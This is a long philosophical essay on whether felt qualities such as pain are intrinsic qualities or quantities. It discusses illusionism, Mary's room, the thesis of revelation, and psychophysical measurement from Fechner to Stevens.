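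Dennett argues that even perfect tests could fail to settle whether a person's qualia have changed. He imagines that surgeons have rewired Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase eventually adapts until he behaves exactly as before. Suppose physiologists find that the adaptation took place in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. On one interpretation, sugar still produces the salty quale, but Chase's altered memories stop him noticing. On another, the comparison happens before the quale arises, so the original quale has returned. The physiological evidence fits both interpretations. Chase can't tell which is correct either, although he is supposed to know his own qualia better than anything else.

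Chase's wife thinks his original claim is silly: "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" If she is right, the taste depends partly on his reaction to it, so it is not intrinsic. Dennett makes the same point with a pill that cures his loathing of cauliflower. The seller promises that cauliflower will taste exactly the same but he will now like it. Dennett suspects this is a contradiction, and says that after taking the pill he would not know whether it had changed the taste or only his response.

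The story is good evidence that people cannot reliably track their qualia over years. It also raises a problem for any argument that starts from pain and pleasure, because much of the difference between them is that we like one and dislike the other. It is a weaker objection to a contrast felt at a single moment. Chase knows that coffee tastes different from tea when he drinks them together, even though he may not know whether the coffee tastes as it did six years ago.

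Dennett can accept that the coffee and the tea taste different without accepting that either has an intrinsic quality. He suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single zero or one in one of the brain's "registers". All other differences between the two acts of imagining would follow from the effects of that digit.

Frankish (2016) named the approach and gave it a general formulation in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. He compares consciousness to a performer who appears to move objects by thought. Scientists could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, look for a known force that would let the performer do it, or conclude that nobody is moving anything by thought and try to explain the trick. Frankish recommends the last option for felt qualities, which he calls phenomenal properties.

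Frankish defines a quasi-phenomenal property as a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as a felt quality. On his account, when someone looks at a tomato, a complicated brain state leads them to judge, wrongly, that their experience has a simple reddish feel. The same would go for pain and pleasure. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Clark, Frankish says that what we mistake in introspection for simple qualities are "complex patterns of reactions". He can therefore accept that pain and pleasure differ, and that they seem to differ in quality, while denying that they actually differ in quality.

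Some physicalists hold the milder view that felt qualities are real and physical but wrongly seem private, intrinsic or impossible to describe. Kammerer, who defends the stronger view, calls this weak illusionism. Frankish doubts that it is stable. He asks what is left that is still a feel once a physicalist has removed everything that makes felt qualities hard to explain. Someone who identifies the look of red with a place in a structure can answer that the place is what is left. Frankish would then ask why the place counts as a feel, since whatever occupies it might only cause a judgement that there is a feel.

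His main argument is about why people believe in qualia. If we can fully explain a belief by causes that have nothing to do with its object, the belief is no evidence that the object exists. The essay *no ghost in the machine* gives the example of the Cottingley fairies. In the early twentieth century, photographs led many people to wonder how fairies came to be living in an English village. The fairies in the photographs were cardboard cut-outs, and once people knew this, nobody had to explain how fairies had got to Cottingley.

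### Would a system without qualia still report them?

The comparison with fairies works only if people would talk about qualia whether or not they had any. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no conscious experience. By definition it would talk as we do, since the same events would take place in its brain and mouth. Scott Alexander's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* tries to explain why it would talk this way, starting from creatures that have human abilities but no experience, without assuming what they would say about themselves.

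Like people, these creatures can report only some of what their brains do. If they glance at a sign on which the word "the" appears twice in a row, they may report it once, because the part of the brain that produces speech receives a version without the repetition. Alexander then asks how one of them would explain knowing that a rose is red. It would have to say something about having received visual information and examined it. It would not describe the pigments in its eyes, since most humans know nothing about those. Nor would it say that its mouth had just moved and made the word "red", because it can tell speaking from a twitch, as humans can.

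The creature can draw the rose with every petal in place and the right bend in the stem. Describing it in that much detail would take a novella's worth of words, so the creature must receive the information as something like a picture. The colours can't arrive as written codes, because reading a grid of codes would be slow and the creature sees a whole scene in a tenth of a second. Alexander concludes that each point in the picture must come with an immediate, irreducible sense of its colour. A creature that reported this would sound very much like a human describing the redness of red.

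The last step doesn't follow. A machine can process millions of colour codes in a tenth of a second, so speed alone doesn't require a sense of colour. The argument does support the claim that the part of the system that speaks is in the same position as the fruit-sorting program with its gensyms, and would call its colours simple for the same reason.

By the same reasoning, the creature would say that pain and pleasure differ (premise 1), and that the difference is nothing like the one between a mild pain and a severe one (premise 2). Other people's testimony about the contrast is therefore weak evidence for qualities. Alexander admits to being confused by this result, because it explains what people say about experience but not why there seems to be someone having it.

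### Whether seeming to hurt is the same as hurting

A straight stick can look bent in water because its appearance is separate from its actual shape. Pain does not seem to allow such a separation. If someone's hand seems to hurt, it hurts, even if a doctor finds nothing wrong with it. Frankish quotes the philosopher John Searle, who held that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

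*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) frames this objection as a bootstrapping problem, which it credits to Chalmers. Having the impression of being in pain is already an experience, so an illusion of pain seems to require what illusionists deny. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* asks how anyone could be wrong that something exists when they have inescapable evidence of it.

Frankish replies that "seeming to be in pain" has two meanings. It can mean having an inner feel exactly like that of pain, in which case seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain. Illusionists use it to mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful feel. A representation need not have the feature it represents, just as a weather map can show rain without being wet. Realists will say that representing a pain is very different from having one. Frankish answers that this is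 the point in dispute, so it can't be used as an objection.

This reply answers the charge that illusionism contradicts itself, but it gives no reason to believe illusionism. The case for illusionism depends on whether a representation with no feel of its own could make a pain seem as vivid as it does. Frankish calls this the illusion problem, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

Realists can say that people are directly acquainted with their pain before they represent it. Frankish argues that this would not help them know or say anything, because thinking about a pain, remembering it or telling a doctor about it requires a representation, which can be mistaken. Some realists reply that the pain itself forms part of the thought about it. Frankish responds that this would not make the thought represent the pain, just as putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent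 iron.

Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that realism is incoherent however realists connect an experience with knowledge of it. He distinguishes four versions of realism, which differ on whether that knowledge can be mistaken and whether consciousness needs both the experience and the knowledge or only one of them. The possibility of mistakes is especially awkward for pain, because it means someone could sincerely believe they were in agony and feel fine.

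Philosophers sometimes discuss a student initiation that comes close to this. Older students blindfold a newcomer, tell him they are about to burn him with a hot iron, and press ice against his neck. He screams. His expectation may have produced a real pain for a moment, or he may have felt only cold and mistaken it for pain, in which case something seemed to him to hurt but did not. He may not be able to tell afterwards which happened. But the case depends on surprise and lasts about a second, so it is hard to extend to someone who has had a toothache all night.

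Some critics think illusionism is cruel as well as false. The philosopher Galen Strawson has written that if it were true, there would be no suffering and nobody would ever have caused anyone pain. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) answers that illusionists and realists agree that people have pain but disagree about what it is. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a sacred disease without denying that people had seizures. If someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he strongly dislikes and has learned to call pain. On his account, that state is a large set of reactions. It seizes attention, disrupts thought and creates an overwhelming wish for relief, and its badness lies in those effects.

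No single reaction on that list seems to be the pain. *no ghost in the machine* makes this point with the example of someone who burns a hand. Pulling the hand away isn't the pain, since people can feel pain without moving. The belief that they must get to a hospital isn't the pain either, since beliefs don't hurt. The essay uses the example against physicalists who think felt pain is both real and explicable by ordinary science, and then adopts a form of illusionism. But illusionists also have to explain how reactions that don't hurt separately could add up to what people call agony.

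Kammerer devised a harder case, which Frankish discusses. Every night a man called Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or cry out. In the morning he has forgotten it completely, and it has no lasting effect on him. Most people would rather be Piotr's zombie twin, who goes through the same physical and functional states each night but without any felt quality.

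Frankish thinks this preference comes from imagining the two men differently. People imagine Piotr's state by remembering their own worst pain, but they imagine his twin's as a short list of desires and judgements. If they could picture the twin's state in full, he argues, they would be picturing the same thing. He then suggests trying to imagine the felt quality alone. Piotr would have no racing heart, tension or fear, and he would not want the pain to stop or even believe he was in pain. He would be psychologically identical to someone who feels perfectly comfortable, but he would be in agony. Frankish says he can't imagine this, and that if anything the opposite condition, with all the reactions and no extra quality, sounds worse.

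This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the hurt of a pain could exist without any reactions. But quality realists can instead hold that the hurt always comes with the reactions and partly explains them. On this view, Piotr wants relief because of how the pain feels. For Frankish, Piotr's desperation for relief is part of what "how the pain feels" refers to.

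## If we know our feelings without measuring them, are they something other than quantities?

A nurse who wants to know a patient's temperature uses a thermometer. To find out whether her own head aches, she doesn't need an instrument. Quality realists can turn this difference into an argument:

1. People know quantities by measuring them.
2. I know my pain without measuring anything.
3. So what I know, when I know my pain, is not a quantity.

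The argument relies on only one feeling, so doubts about comparing pain with pleasure do not affect it. It also does not settle whether a scientist could measure someone's pain, even if that person knows it without measuring.

### Pointer readings

The first premise makes more sense once one sees that physicists calculate with pointer readings and get pointer readings as answers. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928) describes an exam question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. An experienced student ignores the elephant and looks for its mass. The mass, two tons, is where the pointer stood when the elephant was on the weighing machine. The slope of the hill is the reading of a plumb line against a protractor, and the soft turf becomes a coefficient of friction. The answer, the time the elephant takes to reach the bottom, is a reading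 on a watch.

Eddington thought most physicists of his day already accepted this. Old textbooks had defined mass as the quantity of matter in a thing, but the methods they gave for finding a mass had nothing to do with that definition. After Einstein, he argued, physicists had to define each quantity by the measurements and calculations that produce it. Their definitions are also circular. Electric force is what moves an electric charge, and an electric charge is what exerts electric force, so nobody can learn from these definitions what charge is in itself.

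Eddington made one exception, for his own brain. A physiologist who examined it would get another list of pointer readings, but Eddington claimed to have "an insight which is not limited to the evidence of the pointer readings". He knew that whatever lay behind those readings could think. He went on to suggest that something similar lies behind all pointer readings, and later philosophers developed this suggestion into theories of where qualities belong in nature.

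Eddington therefore supports both premises, but his definition of a quantity weakens the conclusion. If a quantity is the result of a measurement, the argument shows only that my pain is not the result of a measurement I have made, which a label theorist can accept. In the more usual sense of "quantity", a boulder's mass is a quantity even if nobody has ever measured it. Premise 1 is then a claim about how people find out about quantities, and it could be false.

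### Russell's blind physicist

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell reached a similar contrast by asking what we can infer from our perceptions about their causes. If a red patch and a green patch look different, the light from them must differ in some way, because different effects need different causes. But we can infer only the structure of these causes, not that the two lights differ in anything like the way red differs from green. For Russell, two systems share a structure when we can pair off their members so that related members of one always have related partners in the other. A gramophone record shares a structure with the music it plays, although a groove is nothing like a sound.

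On Russell's view, physics describes the pattern of causes in the world but not what the causes are in themselves. Our own percepts, such as noises and patches of colour, are the only things we know "otherwise than abstractly". Russell pointed out that a blind man could know all of physics and still not know something that sighted people know. He added that physics can't rule out two percepts having the same structure but different qualities.

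Russell thought percepts were events in the brain, and that with the help of psychology we could probably infer their qualities from their physical properties. He also warned that a percept often has a structure that the person having it cannot perceive. A feeling that seems simple might therefore be a complicated pattern of magnitudes, as label theorists think.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) argued that Russell's theory needed changing because of what it implies about the parts of nature that nobody perceives. If we know only the structure of those parts, we know very little about them. Given enough objects, we can always relate them in a way that has whatever structure we like, much as we can arrange any ten people into a family tree on paper. If physicists know more than how many things there are, they must know something about which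 relations hold, such as that one event causes another. So the contrast between abstract physics and concrete experience is less sharp than Russell made it.

### Three dots and two bags

If three dots flash on a screen, most people can see that there are three without counting. Someone who picks up two shopping bags can usually feel which is heavier. The number of dots and the weights of the bags are quantities, so people can know about quantities without measuring them.

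Even measurement depends on knowing something without measuring it. The person who weighs Eddington's elephant has to see where the pointer is. If he needed a second instrument to measure the pointer's position, he would have to read that instrument too, and so on for ever. So if people could know quantities only by measuring them, they could never know any.

Realists can reply that these judgements rest on felt qualities. The shopper feels more strain in one arm and infers that the bag on that side is heavier. The weigher relies on how the pointer looks. On this view, people know only their feelings directly, and they know quantities by measuring them or inferring them from feelings. But realists who reply this way assume that the strain in the shopper's arm is a quality and not an amount, which the argument was supposed to prove.

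There is also good reason to think the shopper does measure something. Muscles and tendons contain sensors that respond to stretch and tension, and the brain combines their signals with other information. If two boxes weigh the same but one is much smaller, the smaller one feels heavier, even to people who know the weights are equal. So how heavy a box feels depends on its size as well as its weight, though the person lifting it isn't aware of making any adjustment. Eddington himself says that someone watching the elephant uses the retina "as an indicator" and takes frequent readings from it.

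A nervous system can thus measure something without its owner knowing how, or even that it is doing so. Premise 2 is true if it means only that I am not aware of measuring anything, but it may be false if it means that no measurement takes place. Nerve fibres fire faster when a stimulus is stronger, and a felt pain could be the result of a measurement process we are unaware of. A realist can still say that the result is a quality, but the fact that I know my pain easily is no evidence for that, because an automatic measurement would seem just as easy.

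### From how we know a thing to what it is

A parent can test the temperature of a baby's bath with an elbow or a thermometer. These are very different ways of knowing the same quantity. The argument from measurement infers what feelings are from how we know them, so it needs another premise to justify that step.

In *How to Measure a Quale*, Osvaldo Pessoa (2019) identifies the missing premise in a related argument against physicalism. The argument starts from the claim that people can know their qualia, but nobody can know them through the descriptions and measurements of physics. It concludes that qualia are non-physical. This follows only if those descriptions and measurements could in principle give us knowledge of every physical thing we can know at all. Pessoa rejects this premise. He thinks qualia are physical qualities of brain tissue, and that measurements miss them because measurements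 capture only relations. The argument from measurement leaves even more to prove, because I could know my pain without measuring it even if a scientist could also learn everything about it by measuring.

The thesis of revelation is that a person who has an experience is in a position to know its whole nature. If so, and if pain were a quantity, anyone who attended carefully to a pain could discover that it was one. People who attend to their pains find only the hurt, so a realist who accepts revelation can conclude that pain is not a quantity.

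In *The Argument from Revelation* (2006), Daniel Stoljar illustrates the thesis by contrasting an itch with a diamond. If revelation is true, someone with an itchy toe has nothing left to learn about what an itch is, only further facts about itches, such as who had one and when. But someone can have a diamond in their pocket without knowing what diamonds are made of.

Michelle Liu's *Revelation and the Appearance/Reality Distinction* uses two statements about triangles to explain what kind of knowledge revelation requires. "Being triangular is having a three-sided closed shape" states what it is to be triangular. "Being triangular is having whatever shape makes something a triangle" picks out the same property without stating what it is. Revelation requires the first, more demanding kind of knowledge. A person looking at a calm sea may be able to say only "this blue is like *that*", but a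 supporter of revelation holds that "that" stands for a full understanding the person can't put into words.

### Whether experience reveals its own nature

Revelation has some intuitive appeal. We expect chemists to tell us more about what diamonds are, but it is hard to imagine anyone discovering more about what an itch is than how it feels. Liu suggests that this intuition helps explain why people are still drawn to dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. Cortesi, in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, reports wide agreement that moderate versions of revelation can seem plausible, although most versions conflict with physicalism.

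Stoljar thinks there is no reason to believe that people know the nature of a feeling just by having it. People are usually sure that they have an itch, but someone can also be sure that there is a diamond in their pocket without knowing its chemistry. People also understand what an itch is in the everyday sense, but most people understand what a diamond is in that sense, and could pick one out at a jeweller's, without knowing its chemistry either.

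Ordinary mistakes about feelings do not refute revelation. Liu allows that someone may be too busy to notice their anxiety, because revelation is only a claim about what a person could know by paying attention. Dennett's guitar note is not a counterexample either, because listeners could hear the overtone once they knew what to listen for.

The serious problem is that we cannot tell by attending to a feeling whether we have found everything about it. People who attend to a toothache find nothing that seems like a firing rate, but this counts as evidence that the toothache isn't a pattern of firing rates only if they would have found the pattern had it been there. The fruit-sorting program, which had no access to the numbers behind its gensyms, might wrongly conclude that it knew everything about how strawberries looked to it. The label view therefore predicts that revelation would seem true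 to us even if it were false, so the intuition doesn't count for much against that view. Eddington accepted that his brain contained carbon and that he had not learned this by knowing his own mind.

A weaker version of revelation is easier to believe but gives the realist less support. Stoljar suggests treating the knowledge as tacit, because itchy people plainly don't have the nature of itchiness consciously in mind. But if the knowledge is tacit, pain could be a quantity and people in pain could know this without realising it, so their failure to notice any quantity wouldn't prove that pain isn't one.

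*Essence, Revelation, and Physicalism* (2021) discusses another objection, from Antonin Broi. He argues that revelation has counterintuitive results when combined with the view that a colour's look is its place in a quality space, a map of how colours differ. For example, someone who had seen only one shade of red would apparently be able to know how it differs from shades they had never seen. A realist can reject that view of colour, but anyone who keeps it has to qualify revelation or give it up.

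### Mary and the knowledge argument

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, gives realists a stronger argument:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision.
2. When she sees a red rose, she learns a new fact.
3. So some facts are not physical.

Mary has the results of every possible measurement before she leaves the room, so the argument does not depend on her failing to measure anything. The question is whether those results left anything out. The argument does not need full revelation either, since Mary only has to learn something about the experience of red, not everything. We can apply it to quantities by replacing "physical fact" with "fact about quantities and relations". Mary already knows these facts too, such as how strongly each kind of cone responds to the rose and how similar people judge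 any two colours to be.

David Lewis and Lawrence Nemirow deny that Mary learns a fact when she first sees red. They think she gains abilities, such as recognising red by sight, imagining it and remembering it. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling gains a skill on their first successful ride, not information missing from the books.

Tye raises a problem for this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the rose is a very specific shade, red-17. While Mary looks at it, she knows what it is like to see that shade. But human memory for colour is too coarse to retain it. If she later sees red-17 and red-18, she can't reliably say which matches the rose, and she can't imagine red-17 exactly. She seems to have had the knowledge without any of the three abilities. Lewis could add an ability that lasts only while she is looking, such as picking out the shade in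 front of her. A realist will reply that she is obviously picking out how the shade looks.

According to another reply, Mary does discover something, but not a new property. A student can know that Cicero was an orator and later learn that Tully was one, without realising that both names refer to the same man. Similarly, while still in her room, Mary could have known a property as a pattern of brain activity, and later come to think of the same property as "this red". Philosophers call "this red" a phenomenal concept, meaning a concept that people use to think about an experience from the inside. If this reply works for physical properties, it also works for quantities, because "this red" could refer to a set of magnitudes that Mary had already read about.

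Chalmers and others object that Mary's old and new concepts are so different that they must refer to different properties. Physicalists need to explain why a phenomenal concept seems to introduce something new when it does not, and Tye says they have not agreed on an explanation. He has also suggested that the idea of a special kind of concept for experiences may be confused. Trogdon argues that revelation fails as a direct objection to physicalism but may undermine the reply from phenomenal concepts. If thinking "this red" reveals the nature of the experience, it should also reveal that the experience is a pattern of brain activity, and it doesn't. The reply therefore works best if revelation is false.

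Jackson eventually rejected his own argument. In 1982 he had held that qualia have no effects on the physical world. If so, physical events in Mary's brain would make her say "So that is what it's like to see red" whether or not she had a red quale, and her surprise would be poor evidence for one. By the late 1990s he accepted physicalism. He later argued that to see red is to be in a state that represents things as being a certain way, and that we mistake what the state represents for a special property of the experience. On this view, Mary enters a new kind of state and gains the abilities that Lewis described, but she learns nothing about the world that her books left out. Jackson's change of mind doesn't refute the argument. A realist can avoid the problem that troubled him by holding that qualia do affect what people say, but must then explain how they do so alongside the physical causes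 of Mary's words.

### The Quantification Horizon Theory

In *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, T. R. Le (2017) claims that nobody can quantify a quale. Le argues that scientists can measure a pain's causes, its effects and its relations to other experiences, but not how it feels in itself. Le takes this as a starting assumption and offers some reasons for it.

One argument that feelings are something other than quantities is that a complete written description of a pain does not hurt. Le concedes that this proves little, because a description of fire does not burn either. Pessoa gives the example of a computer model of a hurricane, which isn't wet. Le still thinks pain is different, because we can fully state a fire's temperature without conveying any sensation, whereas with pain the sensation is what we want to describe.

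This difference helps the realist only if a full set of quantities would leave the sensation out. Heat is essential to fire, and a page describing fire isn't hot, but that doesn't show that temperature isn't a quantity. Likewise, the fact that a page describing pain doesn't hurt adds nothing to the realist's case. A better test is whether a reader who understood the whole book but had never felt pain would still have something to learn. That reader is in Mary's position, so the replies about abilities and concepts apply to both of them.

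Le also argues that a number can relate to a quality in only two ways. It can name the quality, as if we called deep blue 7 and light blue 31, but then any other numbers would do. Or it can measure the quality, but measurement captures only relations, such as "twice as long" or "midway between". So no number can capture what the quality is in itself. But the same reasoning applies to mass, which is still a quantity. "Five kilograms" relates one mass to others without capturing what mass is in itself. Le also needs to claim that we know something about blue beyond its relations, which a label theorist will deny.

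The theory then proposes a mathematical sign of qualia. Suppose a system requires a quantity that meets certain conditions, and let R(x) be the set of values that meet them when the system is in state x. R(x) usually contains at least one value. When it is empty, Le calls the state singular. Le conjectures that a system has an experience exactly when its own attempt to determine a quantity fails because R(x) is empty.

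A set of unusual dice shows how such a failure can happen. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, each on two faces. Die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. On average, A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. Now suppose a device must give each die a rating, with the winner of each pair at least one point ahead:

a − b ≥ 1, b − c ≥ 1, c − a ≥ 1

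The three left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides add up to 3, so the ratings would have to make 0 at least 3. No ratings can do this, even though we know every fact about the dice. Le suggests that human experience occurs when comparisons within the brain form loops like this one.

Le connects the loops with qualia because they resemble each other. We can measure everything around a quale but not the quale itself, and we can measure every comparison in the loop but not find the ratings. Le admits that this resemblance does not prove the connection. It is also fairly loose, because a quale is supposed to exist without having a numerical value, whereas the ratings do not exist at all. The theory also implies that a simple machine would have some minimal experience if it kept revising its ratings and could not use them until they met every condition.

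Le regards a plain blue wall as the main open challenge. People see it continuously, but it presents no conflicting information, and nobody has shown why the brain would contain an impossible loop while looking at it. If researchers found such loops, they could in principle cut each one at a single link while leaving the person able to tell blue from green. Le's theory predicts that all experience would then stop. If the person still said the wall looked blue, the researchers would have to decide whether to believe them.

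## Are feelings themselves measurable quantities?

A hospital patient rates her pain as 6 out of 10 in the morning and 3 in the evening. The ratings might mean only that her pain was milder in the evening. If pain were a quantity with a zero, like mass, it would also make sense to say that her pain had halved.

### What it takes to be a quantity

Mathematicians usually require more of a quantity than that it comes in ordered degrees. In 1901 Otto Hölder gave seven axioms for continuous quantities, and length satisfies all of them. If two lengths are not equal, one is longer. Any two lengths add up to a third that is longer than either, whichever order we add them in. There is no shortest length, and there are no gaps between lengths. Michell (1997), a psychologist who doubts that psychologists measure as much as they think they do, explains that real numbers can express the ratios between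 magnitudes with this structure. If three equal rods laid end to end match a longer one, the longer rod is three times the length of each, whether we use inches or centimetres.

Joining rods end to end adds their lengths, so it is easy to confuse adding lengths with joining objects. But mixing two cups of water at 40 °C gives water at 40 °C. Temperature is still a quantity, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees and a rise from 20 to 30 add up to a rise from 10 to 30. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, uses temperature and density to show that degrees of an attribute can add up even when joining the objects that have it does not add them. So the fact that we can't join headaches as we join rods doesn't show that pain is not a quantity.

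### What different scales allow

Geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch which, on a scale that runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. The scale is ordinal, meaning that any other rising series of numbers would record the same scratches, so diamond's 10 and apatite's 5 don't show that diamond is twice as hard. These limits may come from the scratch test rather than from hardness itself, since other tests put hardness on a scale with meaningful ratios, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

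An interval scale requires people to put differences in order as well as degrees. The comparisons also have to fit together. If the step from a to b equals the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c equals the step from b′ to c′, then the whole step from a to c must equal the one from a′ to c′. Given enough degrees in between, we can then assign numbers whose differences mean something, although we still have to choose a zero and a unit. If x is one such scale, then so is

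y = px + q

for any positive p and any q. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, p is 1.8 and q is 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C become 50, 68 and 104 °F. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, which is why *Measurement and Measurement Theory* denies that "n times as warm" means anything on these scales. But the second gap is twice as large as the first on both.

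On a ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, the zero is not a matter of choice, and only the unit is. The patient's pain has halved only if her ratings form a ratio scale. If they form an interval scale, she can say that a drop from 9 to 6 would have been as large as the drop from 6 to 3. (Whether pleasantness and unpleasantness have a true zero between them is a separate problem.)

An interval scale is therefore a weaker standard for feelings, but not for the differences between them, which add up much as lengths do. The first person who tried to measure sensation relied on this.

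### Fechner's equal steps

Gustav Fechner, a physicist in Leipzig, began with the physiologist Ernst Weber's discovery that the smallest increase in a weight that people can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the weight they already feel. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) quotes an estimate of one third for weights that press on the skin, and explains how Fechner derived a formula from such fractions.

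Suppose that a person begins to feel a weight at 27 grams (an invented figure). The next weight that feels heavier is a third more, or 36 grams, and the ones after that are 48 and 64 grams. Fechner treated each just noticeable step as one unit of sensation, so these four weights produce sensations of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights grow by multiplication while the sensations grow by addition, and a logarithm relates two such series. Fechner's law is

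S = k log(R/R₀)

where S is the sensation, R is the stimulus, R₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can feel and k depends on the sense. In this example, doubling any weight adds about 2.4 units to the sensation, whether the weight was light or heavy to begin with.

Weber's fractions hold roughly over a middle range of weights and lights, though not at the extremes. Fechner's assumption that all just noticeable steps are equally large is doubtful. James asked why a small addition to a small sensation might not be as noticeable as a large addition to a large one. Each step might, for instance, make the sensation a fifth stronger, so that the four weights produced sensations of 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. People would notice the same differences between weights either way, so Weber's experiments cannot show which series is right.

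### Stevens's exponents

In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens tried a more direct method. He asked people to give numbers to stimuli in proportion to how strong they seemed, so that a light which looked twice as bright got twice the number. He reported that for brightness, loudness, heaviness and similar dimensions, "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios", as Stevens put it. This leads to a power law,

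S = kIⁿ

where I is the physical intensity and the exponent n differs between senses. It has the same form as the alternative to Fechner's law in which every noticeable step strengthens the sensation by the same fraction.

Under the power law, doubling a stimulus multiplies the sensation by 2ⁿ, where n is the exponent for that kind of stimulus. Stevens's classic exponent for an electric current through the fingers was 3.5, so doubling the current multiplied the reported intensity by about 11.3. For a patch of light in the dark the exponent was 0.33, so doubling the light multiplied the reported intensity by about 1.26, the figure in Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*. For the length of a line the exponent was 1, so people reported twice the length when the line was doubled.

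These exponents depend partly on how the experimenter measures the stimulus. The energy of a sound increases with the square of its pressure, so an exponent of 0.6 for pressure becomes 0.3 for energy, with no change in what anyone hears. The exponents also depend on the range of stimuli in the experiment. Poulton (1967), in *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, compared 21 of Stevens's dimensions and found that exponents tended to be smaller when the range was wider. Poulton estimated that range alone accounted for 36 per cent of the variation between exponents.

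In the two extreme cases, the strongest shock in Stevens's experiment was only three times the weakest, while the brightest light was a million times the dimmest. If we apply the exponents to those ranges, the reported intensities rise about 48-fold for shock and 95-fold for light, a much smaller difference. One explanation is that people spread a familiar range of numbers over whatever stimuli they get, in which case a narrow range of stimuli would produce a steep exponent.

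Poulton also asked 305 people in Cambridge, mostly housewives, to write down a number for an extreme sensation, such as the most severe shock, the brightest light or the strongest smell of coffee they could experience. One person wrote infinity and another wrote 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Shock had the highest median, at about 1,070, as Stevens's exponents would suggest. Loudness and brightness came next, although their exponents are among the smallest, and across eight dimensions the exponents hardly predicted the order. This test is less damaging than the one about range, because nobody knows how to compare the strongest lights and shocks that people meet in ordinary life.

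A deeper difficulty is that the number someone reports is not the sensation. Poulton mentions the psychologist Fred Attneave's suggestion that reported numbers grow only as the 0.4 power of the experience. If so, brightness itself would grow as roughly the 0.8 power of the light, and the exponent of 0.33 would reflect both how people see and how they use numbers. Stevens's method cannot separate the two. So although the numbers his subjects reported for shock grew elevenfold, this is poor evidence that their pain did.

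### Whether strong sensations contain weak ones

The physiologist Johannes von Kries thought in the 1880s that trying to measure sensations made no sense. Larroulet Philippi quotes him as finding it "simply unfathomable" what it could mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. A loud tone doesn't contain a number of faint tones the way a foot contains twelve inches. Asking whether two increases in sensation were equal seemed to him like asking what length is equal to a second.

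James agreed that feelings are not made of smaller feelings. He wrote that our feeling of pink is surely not a portion of our feeling of scarlet, and that the light of an electric arc does not seem to contain the light of a candle.

In *Time and Free Will* (1889), Henri Bergson objected both to measuring sensations and to calling one sensation more intense than another, which even opponents of measurement continued to do. Protevi's *Chapter 1 of Time and Free Will* summarises his argument that a greater quantity contains a lesser one, whereas a feeling has no extent in which to contain anything. Bergson asks the reader to imagine pushing a pin harder and harder into one hand. The reader would feel a tickle, then a touch, a prick, a pain at one point, and finally a pain that spreads. Bergson thinks these are different sensations, and that we arrange them on a single scale because we can feel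 the other hand pushing harder.

Fechner answered his critics in the last year of his life. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he bases measurement on differences between sensations, so he no longer needs a loud tone to contain faint ones. Suppose someone adjusts the brightness of a surface until it seems halfway between a dim surface and a bright one. The two smaller differences now look equal, and together they make up the larger one. Fechner concludes that the larger difference is twice each of the smaller ones, and that denying this would contradict a tautology. To get from differences to sensations, he gives a sensation the value zero at the point where the stimulus becomes too weak to feel. Any sensation is then equal to its difference from zero.

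He overstates his case when he calls it a tautology. We can define the larger difference as twice the smaller ones only if people's comparisons fit together as an interval scale requires, which experimenters have to test. The early results for light were discouraging. If the two outer lights have intensities of 1 and 100, Fechner's law puts the apparent midpoint at 10. The Belgian psychologist Joseph Delboeuf found midpoints that agreed with the law. But James reports that Julius Merkel, who later repeated such experiments, found midpoints far from the law's value and somewhat closer to the ordinary average, which here would be 50.5. Fechner could accept such a result because he held that measuring differences does not depend on Weber's law. People might compare differences consistently even if his logarithmic law was wrong.

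James's position is closer to Fechner's reply than his mockery of Fechner suggests. James says that when we call one light twice as strong as another, we mean that the distance between them on a scale of brightness seems about as great as that from the weaker light to the bottom of the scale. We are measuring "these DISTANCES", not the ingredients of a sensation. So the example of pink and scarlet refutes the idea that sensations are made up of units, but it does not rule out an interval scale.

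### Steps of different kinds

Fechner's reply does not solve the problem raised by Bergson's pin. If the step from a touch to a prick differs in kind from the step from a prick to a spreading pain, there may be no fact about which step is larger. Michell develops this objection using a scale that doctors use to rate elderly people's independence. Someone who can do everything her neighbour can, and can also climb stairs, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different sorts of loss. Michell thinks neither is a larger or smaller amount of the same thing, so the scale has an order but no distances between its levels.

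Pains could be ordered from mild to severe without there being an exact answer to how much worse one is than another. For example, a moderate pain might differ from a mild one because it throbs, and a severe pain from a moderate one because it brings nausea and fear.

Larroulet Philippi replies that Michell identifies the property with the collection of things we observe. A scientist can instead propose a single quantity underlying them and test whether laws that use it make good predictions, as physicists did with temperature over centuries. He admits that psychologists mostly lack such laws, so his reply leaves open the possibility of measurement without showing that anyone has achieved it.

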